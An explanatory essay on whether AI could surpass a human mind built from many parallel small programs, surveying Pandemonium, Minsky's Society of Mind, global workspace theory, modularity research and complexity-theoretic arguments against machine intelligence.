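# Whether AI can surpass human intelligence if the brain is a massively parallel system of many small programs

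## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do work for which people need thought, such as translating a letter, diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. Many researchers expect such machines to exceed human intelligence eventually. One objection is that the human mind is a huge number of small processes that all run at once, most of which never reach awareness. On this view, thinking is largely a matter of filtering these processes so that the few relevant to the moment shape what a person says or does next. Some people conclude that an engineered mind could never do better than a human one, while others think it could but would go wrong in the ways people do.

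Call each of these limited processes, which does one kind of mental job, a small program. Call the filtering selection: the step that decides which of many active processes gets to shape thought or action. Steps run in parallel when they happen at the same time, and in series when each has to wait for the one before. The argument then goes like this:

1. The brain runs a very large number of small programs in parallel.
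2. Intelligence lies in selection, that is, in picking out the relevant few from everything that is active.
3. Computers work in a different way, or else engineers would have to copy the brain's design to make them intelligent.
4. Therefore machines cannot exceed people, or they would share people's errors.

Working differently from the brain would make computers less intelligent than people only if no other design could produce intelligence, and none of the premises supports that. If engineers did have to copy the brain, the copy would be limited to human intelligence only if nobody could later enlarge it, speed it up or correct its faults. That claim would also need its own argument.

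The conclusion also conflates three claims. The strongest is that machines cannot match people, the next is that they can match people but not exceed them, and the weakest is that they can exceed people but will remain just as fallible. "Just as fallible" could mean that they err as often as people or that they make the same kinds of mistake. Computers beat human masters at chess in the 1990s and later at Go, as the neurobiologist Liqun Luo recalls in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), so the two stronger claims can hold only if they are about something broader than single games. Those victories do not settle the claim about fallibility, since a system can be better than people overall and still make the same kinds of mistake.

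The "million little programs" of the popular version is a figure of speech. Nobody has counted the brain's small programs, and nobody could without first deciding how small a program may be. Harris Georgiou, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, came closest to trying. His paper *Intrinsic dimension estimation of the fMRI space via sparsity-promoting matrix factorization* used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to estimate how many independent processes lay behind the scans. According to ScienceAlert's *Scientists have worked out how many tasks our brains are processing*, there were about 50 at most during tasks that combine seeing and moving, and fewer when people only had to spot an object that appeared twice. Georgiou regarded the number as a range that depends on the level of activation one chooses to count.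 These scans also blur together many neurons and several seconds of activity, so they can reveal only large-scale processes, and the estimate neither supports nor refutes the figure of a million.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives better figures for selection. It measures human behaviour in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes ten bits a second. Speed-solvers who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded take in about twelve. The six million colour receptors of a single eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The brain discards nearly all of this information somewhere between the eye and the fingers, and Zheng and Meister regard the size of the gap as unexplained.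 These figures fall well short of showing that intelligence lies in the filter, because the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, also cuts the data at least tenfold, and few people would call a retina intelligent.

### An exchange from 2014

In January 2014, a participant in a thread for basic questions on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, questioned whether present programming techniques could ever produce intelligence. The participant wrote that computers carry out one computation at a time, and that sharing the work among processors speeds up repetitive jobs but soon brings diminishing returns. The brain, the only known source of intelligence, is highly parallel, which the participant saw as a reason to doubt that a serial intelligence could be built.

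One participant replied that all living things, viewed as signalling networks, consist of masses of similar cells exchanging signals, so an evolved brain would be parallel whether or not that is the best design for thinking. Another added that evolution had produced a parallel intelligence, while people had spent only a very short time trying to build a serial one, on machines that were perhaps barely fast enough.

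This is right about the evidence, since a single example from a process that had only slow cells to build with is weak evidence of what other materials allow. But the reply only removes a reason for doubt and gives no reason for confidence, and one respondent conceded that the necessary algorithms probably did not exist yet. The questioner also made the subtler point that a parallel program typically gives the same operation to many processors, whereas clusters of neurons do different things semi-independently and still coordinate. The others answered that a serial computer can run any parallel algorithm, given enough time. That is true in theory, but it leaves open how much time is enough.

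The brain's parallelism can also be used to argue in AI's favor. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (human-equivalent processing power) starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a task. If a tenth of the work has to run in series, no number of processors will make the whole task more than ten times faster. If intelligence were strongly serial, parallel hardware would be of little help in building it. But the brain is enormously parallel, so intelligence presumably is not strongly serial, and parallel chips should suit it well. Whether the brain's design counts for or against AI depends on the kind of machine one has in mind.

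### Neurons and chips

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells. When the combined effect of these signals passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where the spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists widely believe this is the basis of learning.

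The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, its folded outer layer. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, gives both numbers. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains by the same method implies 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for the argument about AI. Luo estimates in Nautilus that each neuron has on the order of a thousand connections in each direction, which gives the brain roughly 100 trillion synapses on any of these counts.

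Neurons are slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, puts their peak rate at about 200 spikes a second and the speed of axon signals at 120 metres a second at most. Luo gives 1,000 spikes a second as the highest firing rate, while Zheng and Meister give an average of only a few in the mammalian cortex, so 200 is best taken as a round number for a fast neuron. In five milliseconds, an axon signal at top speed covers 60 centimetres, while light covers 1,500 kilometres. Two parts of a brain that had to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds could therefore be no more than 60 centimetres apart.

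A computer processor runs in steps timed by a clock. Bostrom's example of a modern processor runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times the peak rate he gives for a neuron. A core is the part of a processor that carries out a stream of instructions, and ordinary processors have from a few cores to a few dozen or more. A graphics chip, or GPU, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but most of today's AI runs on them. The description of a computer as doing one thing at a time therefore fits a single core but not the machines people now use to build AI.

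The slowness of neurons is also the best evidence that the brain works in parallel. People recognise some things within a few hundred milliseconds, and each neural step takes a millisecond or more. *How brains are built* (2017) infers that recognition can involve at most a few hundred steps in series, so vast numbers of neurons must be acting together. Bostrom allows not much more than a hundred steps for anything the brain does in under a second. This shows that neurons work in parallel, but not that many programs do, because one large program spread over a billion neurons would be just as quick. The premise about many small programs needs evidence from psychology and brain anatomy.

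### Language models

Most discussion of whether AI can exceed people now concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program loosely inspired by nerve cells, in which layers of simple units add up numbers from the previous layer and pass on the result. Each connection between units has a weight that sets how much it counts. A large model has billions of weights, which are learned in training rather than chosen by hand. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next word, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of instructions followed well and on problems whose answers a computer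 can check. To answer a question, the finished model produces a word, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Many recent models write out intermediate working, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer.

A language model is therefore both parallel and serial. The chip does most of the arithmetic for a single word in parallel, but it has to produce the words one after another, so the ten-million-fold gap in clock rates is a poor guide to how fast such a system thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, gives the example of the A100, a graphics chip that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second. Multiplying two large tables of numbers, the basic operation in these networks, takes it about 100 microseconds at good efficiency. A typical model needs about 200 of these multiplications in sequence for each word or piece of a word, which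 takes 20 milliseconds. That is 50 pieces a second, not far from the speed at which people read, so the chip's advantage over a person in a single train of thought is modest. The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, and specialised hardware could shorten the wait a good deal.

It also follows that the third premise offers a false choice between computers that are alien to the brain and computers that copy it. Luo points out that deep learning, the method behind language models, was partly inspired by the visual system of mammals. The strengths of its connections also come from learning, as they do in a brain. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) describes modern AI systems as highly modular, but argues that their modules and their capacity to compute in parallel are under very different constraints from those of the brain. Because the resemblance is partial,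 each shared feature needs to be examined separately before anyone infers a shared limit from it.

### What it means to surpass people

A machine surpasses people if it does better than they do at a stated range of mental tasks. "Better" can refer to speed, breadth or quality. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, but it has no breadth. The EA Forum's *Superintelligence* entry applies the term only to a system whose performance in all relevant domains "vastly exceeds that of any human". A machine could exceed people in important ways without coming near that standard.

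Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms: speed, collective and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is in practice beyond people, much as human language and planning are beyond other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on problems that divide into parts. On a small task such as finding a fact on the internet, someone who thinks and acts ten times faster finishes ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

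Whether AI surpasses human intelligence also depends on whom it is compared with. "Any human" means each person individually, and a system could outdo every living physicist at physics while knowing and discovering less than physicists do together. Companies already exceed their individual members in this way. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes companies as strong examples of collective intelligence but superintelligent only in a limited sense, because Bostrom reserved the term for systems far more powerful than any present human group. A civilisation, with its libraries and centuries of divided labour, is a much higher standard than a company.

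The argument from the brain concerns how a single mind is built, so at most it limits the quality of that mind's thought. A machine that thinks no better than a person might still run a hundred times faster, or work on a problem as ten thousand copies.

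## The mind as a collection of many small programs

The idea that the mind consists of many small programs predates the current debate about AI, and researchers have developed it in far more detail than the popular version. Their models all have many processes running at once and some way of selecting among them. The models differ in how this selection works, which matters here because the argument holds that intelligence lies in the selection.

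### Pandemonium

Oliver Selfridge, an early AI researcher, wanted machines to recognise patterns that nobody could fully specify in advance. His paper *Pandemonium* (1959) gives two reasons for doing this in parallel. Parallel processing is often easier and more natural for the data, and a collection of nearly independent parts is easier to modify than a machine in which every part affects every other.

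Selfridge's design has four levels of simple processes, which he called demons. Data demons store the image and pass it on. Computational demons, now usually called feature demons, each measure one feature, such as a vertical stroke. Each cognitive demon stands for one letter, weighs the evidence for it, and gives out a signal that Selfridge called a shriek. The decision demon then picks the letter with the loudest shriek.

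Suppose the image is a smudged R. The feature demons report a vertical stroke at full strength (1.0), a closed loop at 0.8 and a slanted leg at only 0.5. Each cognitive demon multiplies these reports by its own weights, where a negative weight means that the feature counts against the letter. With invented weights for three letters, the sums are:

| Letter | Weight for stroke | Weight for loop | Weight for leg | Total |
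|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.0 + 2.4 + 2.0 = 6.4 |
| P | 3 | 5 | −3 | 3.0 + 4.0 − 1.5 = 5.5 |
| K | 3 | −3 | 5 | 3.0 − 2.4 + 2.5 = 3.1 |

The decision demon picks R. If the smudge were worse and the leg registered at only 0.3, R's score would fall to 5.6 and P's would rise to 6.1, so the program would read the letter as P. Training can correct this by changing P's weight for the leg from −3 to −5, which lowers P's score to 5.5, so R wins again. A clean P is unaffected because it has no leg.

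The model therefore predicts that people will confuse letters that share features. When experimenters flashed letters briefly or hid parts of them, people mostly made the errors the model predicts, although some of those errors may have been guesses by people who had not seen the letter clearly. Physiologists also found cells in the cat's brain that respond to lines of a particular length and orientation, much as feature demons do. But people identify a letter more easily inside a word than alone, which a program that only adds up features cannot explain. Such a program would need more demons to supply the context.

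Selection is easy in Pandemonium because the task is small. There are only 26 capital letters, and every cognitive demon can give a score each time, on the same scale as the others. A whole mind has no such short list of answers, and it is not obvious how to compare the strength of a memory of last summer with that of a feeling of thirst.

### The Society of Mind

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to a similar view by building a robot. In the late 1960s, they and their students connected a computer to cameras and a mechanical hand so that it could copy structures made from children's blocks. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that no method worked well alone. For example, the robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the image without also using knowledge of which objects were likely to be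 there. The finished system needed hundreds of small programs with names like Move, See and Grasp.

Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) extends this picture to the whole human mind. An agent, his term for a small program, is a process simple enough to understand. An agency is a group of agents that together do something none of them could do alone. The same thing can be both, depending on how it is viewed. In the book's section *1.4 The World of Blocks*, Builder is a single agent to someone watching it build a tower, but inside it is an agency made of parts such as Find and Get. No part has the skill of building, which lies in how the parts are connected.

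Minsky's main device for selection is the K-line, short for "knowledge-line", which he had already described in a 1979 memo. A K-line is a connection that forms when someone solves a problem or has a good idea, and it attaches to whichever agents are active at the time. Activating it later switches those agents back on, which returns the mind to roughly the state that worked before. *8.1 K-Lines*, another section of the book, compares this to repairing a bicycle with red paint on one's hands. Every tool used ends up with red marks, so next time one can start by taking out all the red tools. The analogy also shows a weakness of K-lines, because a wrench that did not fit would have red marks too.

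Active agents can still conflict. In *3.1 Conflict*, Builder tries to make a tower taller while Wrecker is ready to knock it down. Both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. A prolonged conflict weakens Play-with-Blocks against these rivals, and then Play itself against Eat and Sleep, so the child may leave the blocks and ask for lunch. Minsky called this the principle of noncompromise, under which agents that cannot settle a conflict lose control to others instead of having their demands averaged.

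The principle also applies to judgements. When a child sees water poured from a wide glass into a narrow one, one agent in the child's mind detects that the water is taller and another that it is thinner. Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, proposed an administrative agent that answers "more" if only the first is active and "less" if only the second is. When both are active, it gives no answer and leaves the question to other agencies, such as one that keeps track of whether anybody added water. Papert's principle is that some of the most important steps in mental growth depend on finding new ways to manage what one already knows, as this administrator does, and not simply on learning new skills.

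Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, argued that a managing agency must rely on summaries its subordinates prepare, because it would be overwhelmed if it had to deal with everything that happens inside them. On this account, selection takes place at every level of the mind, and no central judge sees all the candidates.

How much of this theory is true remains uncertain. Singh observed in 2003 that few people had tried to build much of it, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments spread through the book. The theory is better evidence that a mind could work this way than that human minds do. Minsky did not conclude from it that machines are limited. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) suggested rewording the usual objection to say that computers cannot do something because all they can do is run intricate processes, "perhaps millions at a time", which removes most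 of the objection's force.

### The global workspace

Global workspace theory is an account of consciousness that the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988. He took the idea partly from early AI programs in which independent processes shared their results on a common "blackboard". The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later proposed how neurons could implement it. Researchers have since looked for similar structures in language models.

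According to global workspace theory, many specialised networks in the brain process information unconsciously and at the same time. They compete for access to a network of long-range connections, the workspace, which sends the winner's information to all the others. Suppose a ball rolls into the road in front of a driver. Networks for colour, shape and movement process the image in parallel. Once "ball in the road" wins, memory can supply the thought that a child may follow, while the systems that control movement prepare to brake.

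*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, a 2009 paper by Raphaël Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, lists three conditions for a sight to become conscious. Neurons in the visual areas have to represent it explicitly. Their activity has to be strong enough and last long enough to reach a second stage, which involves the parietal and prefrontal regions of the cortex. Finally, signals from the senses and amplification by attention must together set off an "ignition", a self-sustaining burst of activity across the brain. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* reviews computer simulations in which a very brief or faint stimulus can fail to trigger ignition. When ignition does occur, the active neurons inhibit the rest, which prevents a second ignition at the same time.

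This makes selection a race with a threshold. Pandemonium has a decision demon that compares all the signals, but the workspace has no such part because the competitors suppress one another directly. Signals cannot win on strength alone, or people would attend only to whatever was loudest and brightest. Attention has to amplify the quieter signals that matter, and something has to direct attention.

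The theory has other gaps. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* points out that it is still somewhat unclear what "broadcasting" means formally. Much of the research behind the theory also relies on priming, in which a stimulus that people do not report seeing affects a later response, and recent work has found faults in many of the methods used. But these doubts mostly concern consciousness. The brain could select information in roughly this way even if the theory were wrong about what makes an experience conscious.

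### Why selection is the hard part

All of these models need a way to find what is relevant. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, acknowledged that in a small domain one could try every method of reasoning on every piece of knowledge and test the results. In most domains, however, this search is far too large.

Parallel processing would let a mind check its individual facts quickly, but no brain could keep a separate process for every combination of facts. If a mind holds a million facts and needs a millisecond to check one, a single process would take about 17 minutes to check them all. A million processes, each responsible for one fact, would take a millisecond. But many facts are relevant only in combination. A friend's nut allergy, for example, matters to the choice of a restaurant only if the restaurant cooks with nuts. A million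 facts form about 500 billion pairs and 170 million billion groups of three. The number of groups of three alone is more than a thousand times the number of synapses in the brain.

A mind also could not work out the relevance of each fact once and store the answer, because relevance depends on the goal. Minsky's example is two armchairs of the same shape, which are equally good to sit in but may differ greatly in weight, price or fragility. Someone choosing a seat can ignore these differences, but someone who has to carry a chair upstairs must consider its weight. K-lines help by reactivating what worked for a similar goal, but the mind must still recognise which past problem the new one resembles, and that is another judgement of relevance.

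Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, proposed a search method that needs less computation, the parallel terraced scan. He used it in Copycat, a program he developed with his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell, who credits him with the architecture (Mitchell, 1990). Copycat solves puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" It keeps a list, called the coderack, of small pieces of code, each with an urgency, and picks among them at random but favours the urgent ones. One piece might detect that two letters are neighbours in the alphabet and, if that looks promising, add further pieces that examine the idea more closely. The program thus checks many possibilities briefly and spends most of its computation on the few that remain promising. A "temperature" controls how random the choices are. It is high while the program has found little structure and falls as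 a consistent interpretation emerges.

A simplified version with fixed stages shows how much work this avoids. Fully examining 1,000 ideas at 100 steps each would take 100,000 steps. If the program instead uses one step on every idea, nine more on the best hundred and another 90 on the best ten, it takes 1,000 + 900 + 900 = 2,800 steps, about a thirty-sixth of the total. However, an excellent idea that looks poor at first may never get a second look, which is one reason for keeping some randomness. The scan also needs a reasonable set of ideas to begin with. Copycat deals with short strings of letters and a small stock of concepts, so its success is weak evidence that the method would work with everything an adult knows.

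These difficulties partly support the second premise, because a mind that could not find what was relevant would be of little use however many programs it had. But intelligence must involve more than selection, which can only choose among what the other processes have produced.

### Specialised modules or general learning

Psychologists have long disputed whether the human mind contains many specialised programs. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argue that it does, and that natural selection shaped many of these programs, or modules, to solve problems our ancestors faced. The economist Robin Hanson draws on a similar picture when he forecasts the progress of AI.

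Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people overlook the 7. In another version, the cards represent four people in a bar: one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged 25 and one aged 16. If the rule is that only adults may drink beer, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Cosmides found a similar improvement with unfamiliar rules from invented cultures, as long as breaking the rule meant taking a benefit without meeting its condition. She and Tooby concluded that people have a specialised program for detecting cheats.

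The two versions of the puzzle, however, are not quite the same problem. In the first, people ask whether a rule is true, while in the second they take the rule for granted and look for someone who has broken it. People might do better at the second because they have learned general ways of reasoning about permission, not because they evolved a cheat detector.

Brain damage provides more direct evidence of specialisation. Some patients can no longer recognise familiar faces but can still name ordinary objects, while a few have the reverse problem. If a single general process handled both, damage to it should harm both. These cases show that adult brains divide the work, but not how the division arose. Damage can also destroy the ability to read while sparing speech. Writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced a reading module, so people must have built that specialised system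 by learning.

Evidence for a general learning system comes partly from the cortex, which has a broadly similar layered structure throughout. In the 1970s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation on different inputs. Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested part of this idea by rerouting nerve fibres in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use the signals to see. In people who have been blind from early life, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

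This flexibility has limits. The ferrets' rewired cortex had less orderly maps of line angles than a normal visual cortex. Regions of the cortex also begin to differ before birth, under the influence of genes. And most of the brain's neurons lie outside the cortex, so even if the cortex were uniform, the rest of the brain might not be.

Much of the disagreement is about what a module is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules as largely innate and sealed off from most of what a person knows. H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban argued in 2006 that being specialised for a function is enough to make something a module. Under their definition, a module may draw on information from elsewhere, occupy scattered parts of the brain and take shape through experience. This makes the claim that the mind is made of many modules easier to defend but also much weaker, since a learned skill such as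 reading could qualify as a module.

The evidence best fits a compromise in which the adult brain has many specialised systems, and general learning builds a large share of them from a rough genetic plan. The first premise holds in that form. But anyone building a comparable mind would not need to write each program by hand, because a good enough learning process could produce many of them.

### What to count as a program

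Estimates of the number of small programs differ widely because people count different things. Minsky's "thousands of different, specialized sub-systems" was a judgement rather than a count. Georgiou's work showed that brain scans reveal about 50 large-scale processes at most.

Anatomy gives much larger numbers. A cortical column is a narrow cylinder of neurons that runs through the thickness of the cortex and whose cells respond to similar things. The narrowest columns have roughly a hundred neurons, so a cortex of 16 billion neurons would contain about 160 million of them. Wider columns of around 10,000 neurons would number about 1.6 million, which is close to the "million little programs", but only because of the width chosen. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether a column does a distinct job.

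Cell assemblies are even harder to count. The psychologist Donald Hebb coined the term in 1949 for groups of neurons that become linked by firing together. One neuron can belong to many assemblies, so the number of assemblies has no simple relation to the number of neurons. Skills are also hard to count, because either recognising a word or reading as a whole might count as one program.

Minsky's *8.4 Partial Mental States* defines a total state as a list of which agents are active and which are quiet. A mind with twenty agents that can each be on or off has 2<sup>20</sup> possible total states, or slightly more than a million. The same mind could correctly be described as twenty programs or as a million ways of behaving, so the size of the number is a poor guide to how hard a mind would be to match.

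### The bottleneck in deliberate thought

However many processes the brain runs at once, people can deliberately keep only a few things in mind, in what psychologists call working memory. George Miller suggested in 1956 that its limit was about seven items, and in a 2001 review Nelson Cowan put it nearer four when people have no chance to rehearse or group the items. Learning can increase how much each item contains without much increasing how many fit. For example, the letters FBICIANASA are ten items to someone who does not recognise the abbreviations, but three to someone who sees FBI, CIA and NASA.

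Global workspace theory attributes the limit to selection. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning* describes specialised systems that can handle a lot of input in parallel because they exchange little information. But a person has to act coherently and cannot walk through two doors at once, so some mechanism must put the systems' output in order. Thought becomes sequential when one content is selected and suppresses the others.

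Minsky and Papert gave a different reason, which Minsky repeated in 1990. A system that works on two unrelated tasks at once has to divide its machinery between them. If each task splits into two again, each part gets no more than a quarter of the machinery, and further splitting eventually leaves almost nothing for each job. The same machinery could instead take part in several jobs, but then the jobs interfere with one another. People can easily imagine a small white ball because separate agents handle size, colour and shape. A round square is harder to imagine because "round" and "square" compete for the same agents, which may leave the mind with no definite shape.

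Either explanation weakens the contrast between a parallel brain and a serial computer. A person doing long division uses vast numbers of neurons at every moment, but still has to finish one step before starting the next.

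## The case that such a mind is hard to surpass

People who doubt that machines could surpass a mind made of many small programs make four different arguments: that such machines are impossible, that they would take centuries to build, that "smarter than people" has no clear meaning, and that people can already understand anything that has an explanation. Popular versions conflate these arguments, although they support different conclusions and some contradict each other.

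### Impossibility

The most sweeping claim comes from Jobst Landgrebe, a software entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith, who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no mathematics can model the brain and the rest of the nervous system well enough to run them on a computer. They describe human intelligence as a capacity of this complex system, whose parts keep changing one another as they interact. Engineers can write equations that predict how a jet engine will behave because it follows a few stable laws, but a brain changes with every conversation. In their view machine learning has the same problem, because a network trained on past cases works only on new cases that resemble them. If human behaviour keeps changing in ways that no sample represents, more data will not help.

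Landgrebe and Smith are right that exact prediction is out of reach. Nobody can predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday or what the weather will be on a particular day next year. But a weather model can still generate typical July days, and an engineer trying to build an intelligent machine doesn't need to predict any particular brain. They also assume that people can build only what they can model. Breeders produced faster horses for centuries without equations for a horse, and the developers of language models understand only part of what happens inside the networks they train. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language, a claim that is harder to defend now that language models write fluently on almost any subject.

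Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof of a narrower claim. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine with human abilities is possible in principle. But they argue that nobody could find one in a realistic time by training it on human behaviour, because that problem is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. For an intractable problem, the steps grow faster than any such power, often like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. With an input of size 100, *n*<sup>3</sup> is a million steps, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years.

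The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw flawless samples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. A string of *n* binary digits describes each situation. From the samples, the engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would:

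Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *A*(*s*) is what the program does in situation *s*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> contains those that people might show in that situation. The margin over chance, ε(*n*), may shrink as the situation's length *n* grows, but no faster than one divided by some power of *n*. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like. A random choice then succeeds 1% of the time, and with *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, the program would have to succeed 1.01% of the time. The engineer's method also does not have to find such a program on every attempt.

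To show that this easy-looking task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives sample inputs, each labeled yes or no, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. A method that solved Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve this one. One could run it several times on the samples, test the best resulting program on fresh samples, and answer "predictable" if that program beat chance. Dr. Ingenia's problem must therefore be intractable too. Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on assumptions about hard problems that computer scientists widely believe but have not proved.

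In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a gap between the proof and its conclusion. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data a fast program could generate, but human behaviour is much more restricted. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar. Some artificial data are impossible for any method to learn, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. To illustrate the gap, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the task of judging whether an image is darker or brighter than mid-grey.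 Every line of the proof still holds, so it would imply that even this trivial task is intractable.

One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including a hash function, so human behaviour must contain parts that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy answers that the training data could include the written steps, or computer code for the same algorithm, either of which might make learning much easier. It would also be odd to call a machine less intelligent than people for failing to guess the output of a secret code, since people cannot guess it either.

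Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since real engineers have much worse data than Dr. Ingenia. The bound does not follow, because the imaginary task is harder in another way: its method must cope with arbitrary data. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more broadly that results in complexity theory set no practical limit on AI or on people, because they mainly concern fully general solutions to problems of growing size. This is slightly overstated, since modern encryption depends on problems that are hard in practice. But cryptographers choose those problems for their difficulty, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is hard to learn in the same way.

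Existing systems are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that machines may succeed in trivially simple situations, but they apply their result to single capacities such as language as well as to the whole mind. A page of text takes more than 20,000 bits to store, so it is not a trivially simple situation. Relatively few of the tens of thousands of possible next words fit, and a language model usually picks one of them, which is far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such systems seem human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously. They may be right, but the theorem sets a far lower standard than seeming human-like under rigorous testing.

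Even if the proof were sound, it would not settle the main question, because a machine can surpass people without resembling them. Programs have learned to play Go better than any person by playing against themselves, without any record of human games. Their training rewarded only winning, whether or not the moves looked human.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) discusses an argument by Jerry Fodor that is closer to the popular one about selection. Fodor held that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of relevance that makes selection hard. The general problem is intractable, but Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly. People forget relevant things and worry about irrelevant ones. If brains rely on shortcuts that usually work, the intractability of a perfect solution is no reason to think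 machines cannot do the same.

In the same paper, Guerzhoy argues from the fact that a physical process on Earth produced creatures with language. If no such process could do this in a feasible number of steps, either the standard assumptions about hard problems are false or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a good reason to doubt that human-level AI is impossible, but it has little bearing on when it might arrive. Evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, while van Rooij and colleagues mainly wanted to refute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable within the next few decades. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and nobody else has proved it.

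### Slowness

Robin Hanson expects machines to eventually become better than people at nearly all mental tasks. But he disputes the "foom" scenario, in which one small project builds a machine that goes within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world.

Hanson made this objection in 2014 in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defined intelligence as the average ability to do many mental tasks, and attributed human intelligence to a brain full of useful modules that evolution had refined. He argued that these modules could also explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Because most tasks use many modules, scores would be correlated even if the quality of each module varied independently, so the correlation need not reflect a single underlying faculty that an engineer could improve. For example, if each task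 drew equally on 60 out of 100 modules, picked at random, any two tasks would share about 36 modules, and people's scores on them would have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6.

Hanson estimated that a system with broad ability needs thousands of good modules. If a thousand modules contribute equally, doubling the quality of one raises the total by only 0.1%, so a large gain requires improving almost all of them. He compared people who hope for a single breakthrough to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. To overtake everyone else, a small project would have to improve its modules faster than the rest of the world combined, and Hanson saw no reason to expect that.

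The best reply is that some changes improve every module at once. Faster chips speed up all of a computer's programs, and Hanson himself thought that cheaper hardware drove most progress in software. A better learning method could also improve every module. Hanson had already argued that a project much better at learning would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Language models are evidence against that, since training them to predict text improved their translation, arithmetic and programming together.

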